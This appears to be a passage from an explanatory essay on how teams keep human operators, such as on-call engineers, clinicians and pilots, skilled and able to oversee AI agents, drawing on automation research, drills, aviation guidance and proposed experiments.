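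But the AI tended to copy the clinician, even though the researchers had told it to reason independently. The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports a check of 58 cases from the trial. When the clinician went first, the AI's answer included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A second opinion that repeats the first is a poor check, so an on-call agent should finish its investigation before it receives the engineer's diagnosis. This is easy to arrange, because the agent can start as soon as the alarm goes off.

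During an outage, waiting even a few minutes for an engineer to write down her diagnosis can harm customers. The agent could instead repair the fault immediately and hide its explanation until she has written hers. Customers would not have to wait for her, but she would not see how the system responds to a repair of her own. This design also improves the practice people get from the cases they see without giving them more cases. The agent in the invented team would still close 368 events without involving anyone.

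### Taking the task back at intervals

Under adaptive task allocation, a task moves between a person and a machine while the work goes on. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this in a simple flight simulation lasting three half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while automation monitored the engines. The automation sometimes missed a malfunction, which participants were supposed to catch. One group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. Another group did so only if they had been monitoring badly, and a control group never did.

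*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of papers from a US Navy research programme, reports results from an experiment of the same design that Parasuraman's group ran with eighteen non-pilots. In the first 40 minutes, all the groups caught only about 35% of the malfunctions that the automation missed. In the ten minutes after the engine task went back to the automation, participants who had done it by hand caught about 60%, compared with roughly 30% in the control group, but this advantage then shrank.

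Experienced pilots did better overall but showed the same pattern. They caught about 70% of malfunctions when they watched the engines themselves and 55% when the automation did. Handing the task back to them for ten minutes improved their monitoring too. In another experiment, with non-pilots, the researchers handed the task back twice, and the gain lasted longer.

Frequent switching may also do harm. In another experiment in Morrison's collection, control of the steering switched 3 to 10 times in a 20-minute session, and a preliminary analysis found that people did worse the more often it switched. The effect seemed smaller when they chose when to switch.

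The ten-minute returns restored attention, which had lapsed within about 20 minutes. That is weak evidence that they would restore a diagnostic skill that has faded over a year. Hilburn, who worked on several of these experiments, noted that the evidence for adaptive automation generally came from control and monitoring tasks, whereas an on-call engineer mostly has to make decisions.

Later research has not filled this gap. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) pooled 35 studies of adaptive automation and found modest average gains of about 0.35 standard deviations in performance and 0.30 in handling failures and related measures. None of the studies measured whether people kept their skills over the long term. Two had people do the task by hand afterwards. One found no difference from people who had used fixed automation, and the other suggested a slight decline. In several studies,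 the machine took work from people who were overloaded, whereas a company that wants its staff to practise would give them work when things are quiet.

Johnson also found that the benefits were smallest and least consistent when a person's own poor performance triggered the switch. People may experience such a switch as a reprimand. In the 1993 figures, taking the task back on a schedule worked about as well as taking it back after poor monitoring, so a team loses little by using a schedule.

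The modern version of this idea is to alternate between working with AI and working without it. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) recommends alternating cycles of aided and unaided problem solving but did not test this. The colonoscopy studies come closest to testing it, and their results differ. The Polish doctors did 47% of their later examinations without AI, and their unaided detection rate still fell. The unaided rate of the Japanese doctors, who had AI in half of their rooms, did not fall. Alternation alone therefore does not guarantee that people keep a skill, though other changes at the Polish centres may explain part of the fall.

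The length of the cycle matters as well. Suppose one engineer in the invented team is on call each week, and the company switches the agent off for one week in every five. Each engineer then has a week without the agent about once every 40 weeks, handles around seven familiar faults in it, and gets very little practice for the next nine months. If the company switched the agent off for one day in five, each engineer would handle the same number of familiar faults over a year, but would get one or two in every on-call week, which comes round every eight weeks.

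Working a whole week without the agent lets the engineer see one event after another, so she may notice that a program needs restarting more often on Friday than it did on Monday. She also finds out what the job is like without it, which she will need to know if the supplier has an outage. But she has to deal with whatever comes, including faults that customers badly need fixed and that the agent would have repaired faster.

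### Reserving some live cases for people

A company can instead leave the agent on and reserve some cases for people. Suppose the on-call team has 380 familiar events a year, and the company reserves 20% of them, or 76, from those the agent would have closed. Each engineer then gets 9.5 extra cases a year. The table is based on an assumed 45 minutes of an engineer's time per familiar fault.

| Share of familiar events reserved | Extra cases a year | Events per engineer | Average gap between an engineer's events | Unusual events as a share of the engineers' work | Extra working hours for the team |
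|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 3 months | 62.5% | 0 |
| 10% | 38 | 8.75 | 6 weeks | 29% | 28.5 |
| 20% | 76 | 13.5 | 4 weeks | 19% | 57 |
| 30% | 114 | 18.25 | 3 weeks | 14% | 85.5 |

At 20%, the reserve adds about seven hours of work a year for each engineer, which is little compared with four hours a week of protected practice. It also leaves faults open for about 51 more hours a year in total, assuming the agent would have cleared each one in five minutes.

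An engineer would now meet any particular familiar fault about once every 22 months, compared with once in 13 years when the agent took nearly everything. A newcomer with an equal share of the cases would meet about nine of the 20 familiar faults in her first year, half as many as before the agent. If the team gave her 30 of the 76 reserved cases, she would meet about 16 of the faults, and her seven colleagues would still get six or seven extra cases each. Giving newcomers more cases reduces output more than an equal split would, because they are usually furthest below the agent's level.

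Nobody knows how large the reserve has to be. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) simulates a rule that people must do some tasks unaided. Human capability settles at 0.159 without the rule, 0.218 if people do 10% of tasks unaided, 0.305 at 20% and 0.418 at 30%, so each additional tenth adds more than the one before. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from field data. Battu's model is less encouraging. With a 20% reserve, the agent would still close 73% of the on-call team's events. If that share stands in for AI use in his model, it is well above the 0.583 tipping point in his example, and the team's capacity would still shrink to zero, though more slowly.

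The company also has to decide which cases can safely wait for a person. *The enrichment paradox* reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, recommends more manual flying during the parts of a flight when the workload is low.

*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), a paper from an AI lab at the bank Santander, proposes a more detailed set of criteria for deciding which jobs to leave to people. It gives each job a score that depends partly on whether people can still do the work by hand, how long an interruption the business can tolerate, how much damage an error would do, and how many other automated systems rely on the result. The lab's own experts chose the weights, and the paper applies the system only to simplified profiles of whole jobs. An operations team could still ask the same questions about single faults. For example,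 a full disk on a server that produces weekly reports can wait an hour, and the engineer can undo a mistaken repair, whereas a failure in an online shop's payment system needs fixing immediately.

The safest cases may teach the least, because engineers learn most about how the parts of a system depend on each other from faults that spread, and those are the most dangerous to leave open. A time limit would let the team include some of these faults. If the agent takes over whenever an engineer has not fixed a fault within 30 minutes, the 76 cases would add at most about 38 hours of delay a year.

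The team must also keep the agent's sorting from revealing the answer. The agent has to diagnose a fault, at least roughly, to recognise it as familiar, and an engineer who receives a case labelled "full disk" has nothing left to work out. She should get the original alarm and the time limit first, and see the agent's diagnosis afterwards.

### Agents that offer alternatives and accept correction

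When a service slows down, an agent might report that a new release is using too much memory and ask permission to undo it. It could instead list two possible causes, the new release and a neighbouring service that keeps retrying failed requests, with the evidence for each and a check that would tell them apart. The engineer could then choose that check or tell the agent to look at the database first. She would keep forming and testing ideas, and would know more about the state of the system if she had to take over. In Battu's model, this kind of AI use would add to exploration.

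The idea fits research on what Hollnagel and Woods call joint cognitive systems, which treats a person and a machine as a single problem-solving unit. Johnson concludes from this literature that a machine should show its current state, intentions and reasons, and that people should be able to overrule it quickly. Showing this information may not be enough, since Skraaning and Jamieson found that visibility did not help operators when the automation carried out the steps of a procedure.

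People also need a reason to examine what the agent shows them. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied 214 people who used an AI for writing tasks, such as analysing a set of product reviews. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, one group had to answer short questions about the plan's assumptions. A second had to say how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

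The questions about assumptions worked best, reducing over-reliance on the AI without making the task more tiring. However, people thought the what-if questions were more helpful, and answering both kinds may have been no better than answering one, or even worse. If the same holds for on-call work, an agent should ask the engineer only one question, such as "What does this repair assume about the database?", and the team should not choose the kind of question by asking engineers which they prefer. But a writer has time to reread a draft, and nobody has tried these questions on people dealing with an outage.

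*AI Watchdog* cites a study of a data analysis system that split its task into goals and assumptions users could edit, which made them better at checking and steering the results. It also cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. An agent should therefore make each hypothesis easy to check, for example by linking it to the log entries that support it. But an engineer who can check a hypothesis with one click gets very little practice at finding evidence.

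A list of hypotheses can also mislead an engineer if the true cause is missing, because she may be busy choosing between the agent's two candidates and not look for another. She could guard against this by writing down her own explanation before she sees the agent's list. The extra steps take time, so a team might save them for unusual incidents, where a wrong first idea does the most damage.

### Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's list of remedies

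In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi collect more than twenty measures for keeping people able to supervise agents. They include all four designs above in some form, as well as breaks, shifts, training, and incentives that reward careful review. They label two as their own proposals. One would track whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise, and the other would track whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires. The other measures draw on earlier literature, which includes recommendations and theory as well as experiments.

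The best-tested items on the list slow a person's acceptance of an AI's answer: recording one's own view first, delaying the answer, and asking about assumptions. Even for these, the evidence comes mostly from short tasks done by people with no professional stake in the result. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people who choose whether and when to see an AI's output protect abilities that constant help would weaken. Buçinca and colleagues tested this arrangement by letting participants click to see the AI's answer, but their study took about 15 minutes and could not show whether abilities lasted.

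Research on skill decay gives good reason for regular work without AI, but the practice is still a proposal for teams that work with agents. Batch review, in which the agent finishes a related set of changes and then presents them together, is also still a proposal. In the invented on-call team, where the agent asked for approval 12 times per event, batch review would cut each engineer's reviews from 552 a year to 46. Each review would be longer, and because the agent would already have made the changes, batch review suits only actions that the engineer can reverse.

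Mitchell and colleagues also describe planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. A manager could give reviewers who miss errors a break or more training. Planted errors would measure attention directly, which is valuable when nearly every real request is correct. But somebody has to think of each one, so the method can't show how a reviewer would respond to a failure that nobody foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a company could use the data to judge performance.

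Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several measures because each addresses a different weakness. This makes sense when one measure limits fatigue and another changes incentives. Giving the same reviewer more questions is riskier, since the two kinds of question in the writing experiment worked no better together than one did alone. They also call for tests of their proposed remedies, and no published trial seems to have followed operators using such a combination for long enough to see whether they handled surprises better.

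### Practising on other people's problems

A company that reserves cases for people gives some customers slower or worse service so that its staff can practise. Few people would object when the fault is a full disk on an internal server, but a patient could be harmed much more seriously. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians with AI were 7 to 10 percentage points more accurate than those without it. If the gap were the same on a hospital ward, withholding the AI from a hundred patients would mean roughly seven to ten more wrong diagnoses. Those patients would be harmed for the benefit of whoever needs a doctor when the AI fails.

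Having the doctor work first and the AI second answers much of the objection. Accuracy in that order was only three points below the best result, so the patient gets most of the AI's help and the doctor still makes a diagnosis. An endoscopist could likewise examine a section of bowel unaided, then look again with the tool switched on. This would take longer, but the patient would still get the AI-assisted examination.

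Hospitals let trainees operate on patients, since there would otherwise be no experienced surgeons in twenty years, but a senior surgeon stands by to take over. This comparison supports letting operators practice live with the AI ready to step in, and gives much less support to switching the AI off.

Whether the 20% reserve is worthwhile also depends on how good the agent is. The earlier example assumed that out-of-practice engineers would fail to contain half of the 20 unusual events each year. Suppose the reserve cut that share to 30%. The team would then have six failures a year instead of ten, so the reserve would do more good than harm as long as fewer than four of the 76 reserved cases, or one in 19, turned into equally serious failures. If the agent could handle 16 of the 20 unusual events itself, the reserve would prevent less than one failure a year, and it would do more harm than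 good if more than about one in 95 reserved cases led to such a failure.

Nobody has measured how much a reserve would improve the engineers' failure rate, so the benefit in this calculation is a guess. The harm to a patient is better established, which makes it hard to justify withholding a better tool in a high-stakes case, especially if simulated practice could teach the same thing. The argument for live practice is stronger where the AI is less reliable. In the meal experiment, people without AI found the right ingredient on the misleading meals far more often than people with it, so withholding the AI on those meals would have helped. But a doctor can rarely tell in advance in which cases the AI will be misleading.

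A hospital that reserves cases for staff to handle without the AI has to decide which patients those will be. If it asks for consent, many patients will reasonably choose the AI, and the practice cases may come mostly from people who don't understand the question or feel unable to refuse. If staff choose, they may pick patients who are unlikely to complain. Choosing by date, as the Polish centres did when they switched their tool on and off, at least spreads the burden regardless of who the patient is. An online service has an easier choice because it can start with its internal systems, where the delays affect its own employees.

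## Drills and unaided tests

Practice away from live work lets operators train without withholding an AI tool from a patient or leaving a customer's fault open. Bainbridge treated such practice as a second choice, after having operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If managers found that idea laughable, she wrote, they would have to provide practice on a simulator.

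### What a simulator can teach

Bainbridge thought a very primitive simulator could teach people the basic behaviour of a process, and that only fast, accurate reactions needed practice on a close copy of the real controls. Simple pictures of a control panel can train people to spot faults that show once the readings have settled, but a fault that shows only in how the readings change needs a simulator that reproduces those changes. For example, an engineer could learn to recognise a full disk from a saved chart, but she would need a running system to learn how a group of services reacts when she restarts one of them.

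Bainbridge warned that "unknown faults cannot be simulated", and that even when designers can predict a fault, they may not know how the plant would behave if it happened. She concluded that training should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Trainers can still use rare faults that they know about and trainees don't, but practice in recognising faults is not enough to prepare people for unknown ones or to teach them which remedy to choose. Bainbridge also found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence.

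In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge saw one good use for a fixed response, buying time when a failure develops quickly. An on-call engineer might practise moving traffic out of a failing data centre until it takes almost no thought, which leaves time to look for the cause. This works only if the engineer practises often and the team knows which kinds of failure to expect.

Software teams have an advantage over the chemical plants of 1983 because they can break a copy of the real system. The trainer chooses the first fault in a staged outage, but what happens next depends on how the system is built and may surprise the trainer too. This makes Bainbridge's warning less severe, although somebody still has to think of the first fault, and a copy without real customers may behave differently from the live service.

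### Refresher sessions in a simulated plant

Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, ran three experiments with 240 engineering students and analyzed data from 226 of them. In the first week, students spent two hours learning to start up a simulated plant that separates waste water into clean water and gas. They had three or four minutes to complete at least 13 steps in the right order and at the right moments. The order was fixed in the first experiment and depended on a temperature in the second. In the third, students had to run a second sequence at the same time.

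In the second week, three of the four groups in each experiment had a refresher of about half an hour. One group practised the procedure four times with the manual available. Another attempted it once, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on them. The third did exercises on a computer, such as putting the steps in order and finding the errors in a faulty sequence, without operating the plant. In the third week, everyone started the plant without help.

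| Refresher in the second week | Fixed order | Branching order | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four practice runs with the manual | 26% | 35% | 35% |
| One test run | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Computer exercises | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |

The table gives the average share of all possible mistakes that students made in the third week. Thirty minutes of practice cut their mistakes roughly in half. Across the three experiments, students who had a refresher made significantly fewer mistakes than those who had none, and practice reduced mistakes more than the single test did. The test reduced mistakes no more than the computer exercises did, and an engineer could do those exercises at her desk. But in the branching task alone, the three refreshers taken together did not significantly reduce mistakes.

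The comparison between practice and testing is not quite fair, because the practice group ran the procedure four times and the test group ran it once. The figures also exaggerate how much people forgot. Students who got no refresher had made only 11% to 27% of possible mistakes at the end of training, but that rate came from each student's best run, while the later rate came from the first attempt.

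Frank and Kluge do not extend their results to gaps of months or years, and all their participants were beginners. They expect job experience to slow skill loss but not stop it. Ruhr University Bochum (2022) similarly reports, in a press release about a review of complex skills, that even minor refreshers have an effect, and that people with more ability, motivation and experience are more likely to keep a skill and transfer it to new situations.

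*What should I do now?* describes two small field studies in the chemical industry, which has no standard for refresher training comparable to those in aviation and shipping. In one, 24 trainee technicians rehearsed emergencies in virtual reality and afterwards made fewer errors and responded faster. In the other, 45 people did game-like teamwork exercises on the job, and their teamwork improved between the first assessment and the last. Half an hour of practice every few months is a small commitment compared with the other remedies. These results are therefore a good reason to keep refreshing the procedures a team already has, but they do not show how a team would handle a situation that no procedure fits.

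### Regulators' advice on manual flying

Airlines combine simulator sessions with practice on ordinary flights. In its 2017 alert *SAFO 17007*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged them to adopt training and policies that keep pilots proficient at flying by hand. Werfelman (2017) reported that the FAA left crews to work out the best circumstances for hand flying by applying the usual principles for managing threats and errors.

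In November 2022, the FAA issued fuller guidance in *Flightpath Management*, which makes every pilot responsible for knowing the aircraft's current and intended path and for being fully capable of flying it by hand. The circular recommends that airlines identify suitable opportunities for manual flying on passenger flights, and that their policies include ways of dealing with malfunctions that have no specific procedure. The FAA lists the circular as active, but airlines do not have to follow it.

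The European regulator, EASA, is more cautious about manual flying on ordinary flights. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a revision of a 2013 bulletin, EASA accepts that continuous use of automation could weaken pilots' handling skills. It encourages airlines to emphasise manual flying in training and, when feasible, on ordinary flights. Some European airlines require full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever they can below a certain height. EASA notes that the American circular allows for extensive manual flying in normal operations, but it wants airlines to carefully assess workload, weather, traffic, the crew's experience and other conditions first. Its recommendations are not mandatory either, and it judged that the concern did not justify a binding directive.

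EASA also asks airlines to use recorded flight data to check whether manual flying leads to more or larger deviations from normal precision. Other industries could benefit from similar checks, which would measure how much precision operators lose when they practise manual control.

Voluntary guidance helps only if airlines adopt it. FAA's *Survey of Industry's Response to Safety Alert for Operators (SAFO) 17007* (2022) set out a plan to ask US operators how they had used the 2017 advice, when the agency expected pilots to have fewer chances to practise. The guidance is also not evidence that pilots who follow it handle surprises better. Manual flying mainly exercises aircraft handling, and the 747 pilots in the simulator study had more trouble with mental tasks.

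### What software companies say they do

In Google's published account, Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue against artificially preserving manual repair skills. They describe no drills, though Google may run some.

Engineers still take some part in the diagnosis, as they can comment on each step of the agent's investigation or redirect it. When an engineer reports that an incident is under control, the system suggests which repair solved it, and she accepts, corrects or rejects the suggestion. Google designed this step to collect reliable data for testing its agents. Those tests depend on engineers who can recognise the right repair, and an engineer who rarely diagnoses incidents may accept a suggestion because it sounds plausible. That would give Google a reason to maintain engineers' diagnostic skill even if it intends agents to do nearly all the repairs.

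Google also uses AI to build timelines that show what responders did during past incidents and which explanations they considered, based on their chat messages, notes and commands. It uses these timelines to improve its agents and its written instructions for responders. The timelines would also make good training material. A trainer could stop one ten minutes into the incident, ask an engineer what she would check next, and then show her what the responders found.

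Vendors recommend practice more strongly. InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response*, a news report from August 2026, covers a discussion among people from Chime, Reed's employer, and from Uptime Labs and Rootly, which sell incident-response products. To replace lost practice, the report recommends game days, in which a team responds to a staged failure, and tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imaginary one. It also recommends chaos engineering, or deliberately causing faults in a running system to see how it responds.

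These are sensible suggestions, but the report contains no data on whether they keep engineers skilled. Companies that sell incident-response products also benefit when customers worry about incidents. Chaos engineering may provide less practice than it seems to. If an engineer shuts down a server and the system recovers by itself, the test has succeeded, but nobody has practiced diagnosing a fault. To train people, the team has to choose a fault that the automation cannot fix, or switch the automation off.

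### Varying drills so that people have to think

A team that repeats the same staged outage every quarter will get faster at handling that outage. Frank and Kluge, in *The effects of general mental ability and memory on adaptive transfer*, distinguish temporal transfer, using a learned procedure after a long gap, from adaptive transfer, using existing skills in an unfamiliar situation. Operators need adaptive transfer to handle a surprise, but the refresher experiments tested only temporal transfer.

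In the adaptive experiment, 33 engineering students learned to run the simulated waste-water plant in normal operation. Two weeks later, they faced a task they had not trained for. Students with higher general mental ability did better, while the researchers found no effect of memory. This fits the idea that adapting takes more than recalling steps. But the sample was small, and because none of these students had a refresher, the experiment cannot show whether drills would have helped.

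Frank and Kluge also review research on how people reuse old solutions. People are more likely to remember an earlier case if the new one looks similar on the surface, but applying the old solution correctly depends on whether the two cases share the same underlying structure. A trainer can use this by varying the symptoms and the cause separately. In one drill, a shop's payment page slows down because a new release uses too much memory. In the next, the same page slows down and the same alarm sounds, but the cause is a neighbouring service that keeps repeating failed requests. In a third, repeated requests slow down the search function and set off a different alarm. Engineers who then compare the three cases can see which signs distinguished the causes. Past research found that comparing examples and learning from cases affect how well people adapt.

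The trainer can also take away something the team relies on, such as the main dashboard or the colleague who knows the database best. Some drills should leave the AI agent on and have it make mistakes. In the meal experiment, people given misleading AI suggestions did far worse than people with no AI. An engineer who has practised only with a correct agent, or with none, has never practised overruling a wrong one.

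*Negative transfer of training of suboptimal degrees of variability* (Landman, Pennings and colleagues, 2022), a report for the FAA, is about the risk that the wrong amount of variation in training leaves people worse at handling new situations. If undoing the latest release solves ten drills in a row, engineers will probably try it first in the eleventh, even when it makes things worse. Complete beginners, however, may learn little from faults that have nothing in common.

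Good drill scores don't prove that the drills prepare operators for real incidents. The National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991), a review of methods for improving human performance, warned that people may do well in training through rote memory or by using cues that don't exist on the job. Trainers who never see how people perform afterwards may keep choosing methods that produce high training scores. A company's drill designers should therefore also study its real incidents.

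There seems to be no study showing that varied drills prepare on-call engineers for unfamiliar faults. The argument for them rests on reasoning about how people apply what they know to new problems, and on experiments with students. Varied drills are still probably better than repeating a script, because a scripted drill gives no practice in diagnosis.

### Why fast repairs say little about people

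A good agent can shorten a company's average repair time even while its engineers are losing skill. In the invented on-call team, suppose that engineers working without the agent took 45 minutes to fix a familiar fault and two hours to fix an unusual one, for an average of 49 minutes over 400 events. Now suppose the agent fixes 368 familiar faults in five minutes each and the engineers still take 45 minutes over the other 12, but they have lost enough skill that each of the 20 unusual faults takes them six hours. The average has fallen to 24 minutes, even though the engineers take three times as long over the faults that only they can fix.

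Looking at the 20 unusual events separately would help, but they vary so much that one difficult year could look like a loss of skill. Battu makes a general distinction between output on familiar tasks, how much people explore, and their capacity to adapt. A study should measure all three, or change the conditions so that the capacity to adapt shows. A drill with the agent switched off is an easy way to change the conditions.

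### Using a drill as a test

The fault in an unaided test has to be new to the engineers taking it. The team could adapt one from another company's published incident report, combine two faults that have never occurred together, or ask someone from a different team to design one. Afterwards, the engineers should say whether they had seen a similar fault before. The agent and its usual summaries must be turned off during the test, while the ordinary logs and charts stay available.

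Diagnosis and recovery need separate scores. An engineer can restore a service by restarting everything without finding the cause, or find the cause but choose a repair that breaks something else. Battu suggests measures including the time taken to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, the speed of recovery, and unaided performance after conditions change. He also suggests tracking how many solutions people try and how much those solutions differ, as a sign of exploration. The number of solutions is harder to interpret, since an expert may succeed on the first try while a beginner tries several solutions that fail. The scorer should not know how much each engineer has been relying on the agent.

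The team should also record each person's recent practice, including how many faults they diagnosed by hand in the past six months, when they last did so, and which drills they have done. Without that record, a manager can't tell whether an engineer scored poorly because they need practice, have never learned this part of the system, or met an unusually hard fault. Even with it, the team can't be sure that practice raises scores, because people who practise more may already be better engineers.

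A drill is still an imperfect test. Engineers who know they are in a drill expect something to be wrong, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they would notice trouble during a quiet shift. They also learn from taking part, so a team that is tested regularly may lose skill more slowly than one that isn't. And once colleagues have talked about a fault, it can no longer test how they handle an unfamiliar one.

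### How many drills a fair test needs

Suppose that engineers without an agent solve 80% of unfamiliar faults in drills, and researchers want to know whether a year of working with one lowers this to 60%. By convention, they might accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The usual formula for the number of drills in each group is

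n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 81

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two chosen probabilities, and 0.7 is the average of the two success rates. The study therefore needs about 162 drills in total.

A team of eight in which everyone does one unaided drill a quarter produces 32 results a year. Comparing one year with the next, the team would detect a fall in its success rate from 80% to 60% only about four times in ten. The rate would have to fall from 80% to about 47% for the team to have an 80% chance of detecting the decline. A small team can therefore lose a good deal of its ability while its drills show "no significant change", so that result should not reassure its manager much.

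If each engineer did one drill and all the scores were independent, ten teams of eight with an agent and ten without would supply nearly enough results. But teammates share habits, mentors and systems, so their scores tend to be alike and each one adds less information. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between teammates' scores, each group would need 1.7 times as many people, or about 17 teams.

Researchers would need fewer results if they used a finer measure than success or failure. If the success rates reflect an underlying score that follows a bell curve, measuring that score directly would take about 45 independent results in each group instead of 81. Comparing the same engineers before and after they start using the agent also helps, because it removes the differences between people. However, anything else that changed during the year could then explain the result. In either design,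 both groups of results should come from the same set of faults, or a harder set could look like a loss of skill.

### Battu's proposed experiment

Battu proposes randomly assigning teams different histories of AI use that end at the same level, then comparing how they handle new kinds of problem. This would test whether past reliance matters once current use is the same, which comparing teams with and without an agent cannot show.

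A study of on-call teams could compare three groups over 18 months. The first would let the agent handle half of the familiar faults throughout. For the first year, the second would let it handle nearly all of them and the third none, and then both would switch to half. All three groups would be working the same way by the end, when they would be tested on unfamiliar faults with the agent off. If they did equally well, only current use would matter, and Battu's idea of a capacity that people build up and run down would be unnecessary. If the second group did worst, and randomly assigned retraining closed the gap, the idea would gain support.

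That result alone would not establish a tipping point, since people who recover slowly would also still be behind after six months, so the teams would have to keep taking tests after the retraining. The team in the earlier example used AI for half its work and had a capacity of 0.25. If retraining raised its capacity only to 0.28, it would decline again, but if retraining raised it to 0.32, the team would recover without further help. If a weak capability is no harder to rebuild than a strong one (γ = 1 in his equation), the team's capacity would climb to about 0.80 after either amount of retraining, or with none.

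Battu suggests a second experiment where teams would use the same AI model through different interfaces. One would show the AI's answer immediately, and the other would first prompt people for their own diagnosis and give them several alternatives to judge. Later tests without AI would show whether the second design preserves people's abilities. The short studies of forcing steps could not show this.

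Both experiments would be expensive. The first would need 51 teams, 17 in each of three groups, whose employers let researchers decide for more than a year how much the teams use an agent. Battu's cheaper alternative is to follow companies that adopt AI at different times until an outside change affects all of them, such as a cloud supplier retiring a service they use, and to measure how quickly each one adapts. But companies choose when to adopt, and an early adopter may have been quicker to adapt all along, which would hide any capacity it had lost.
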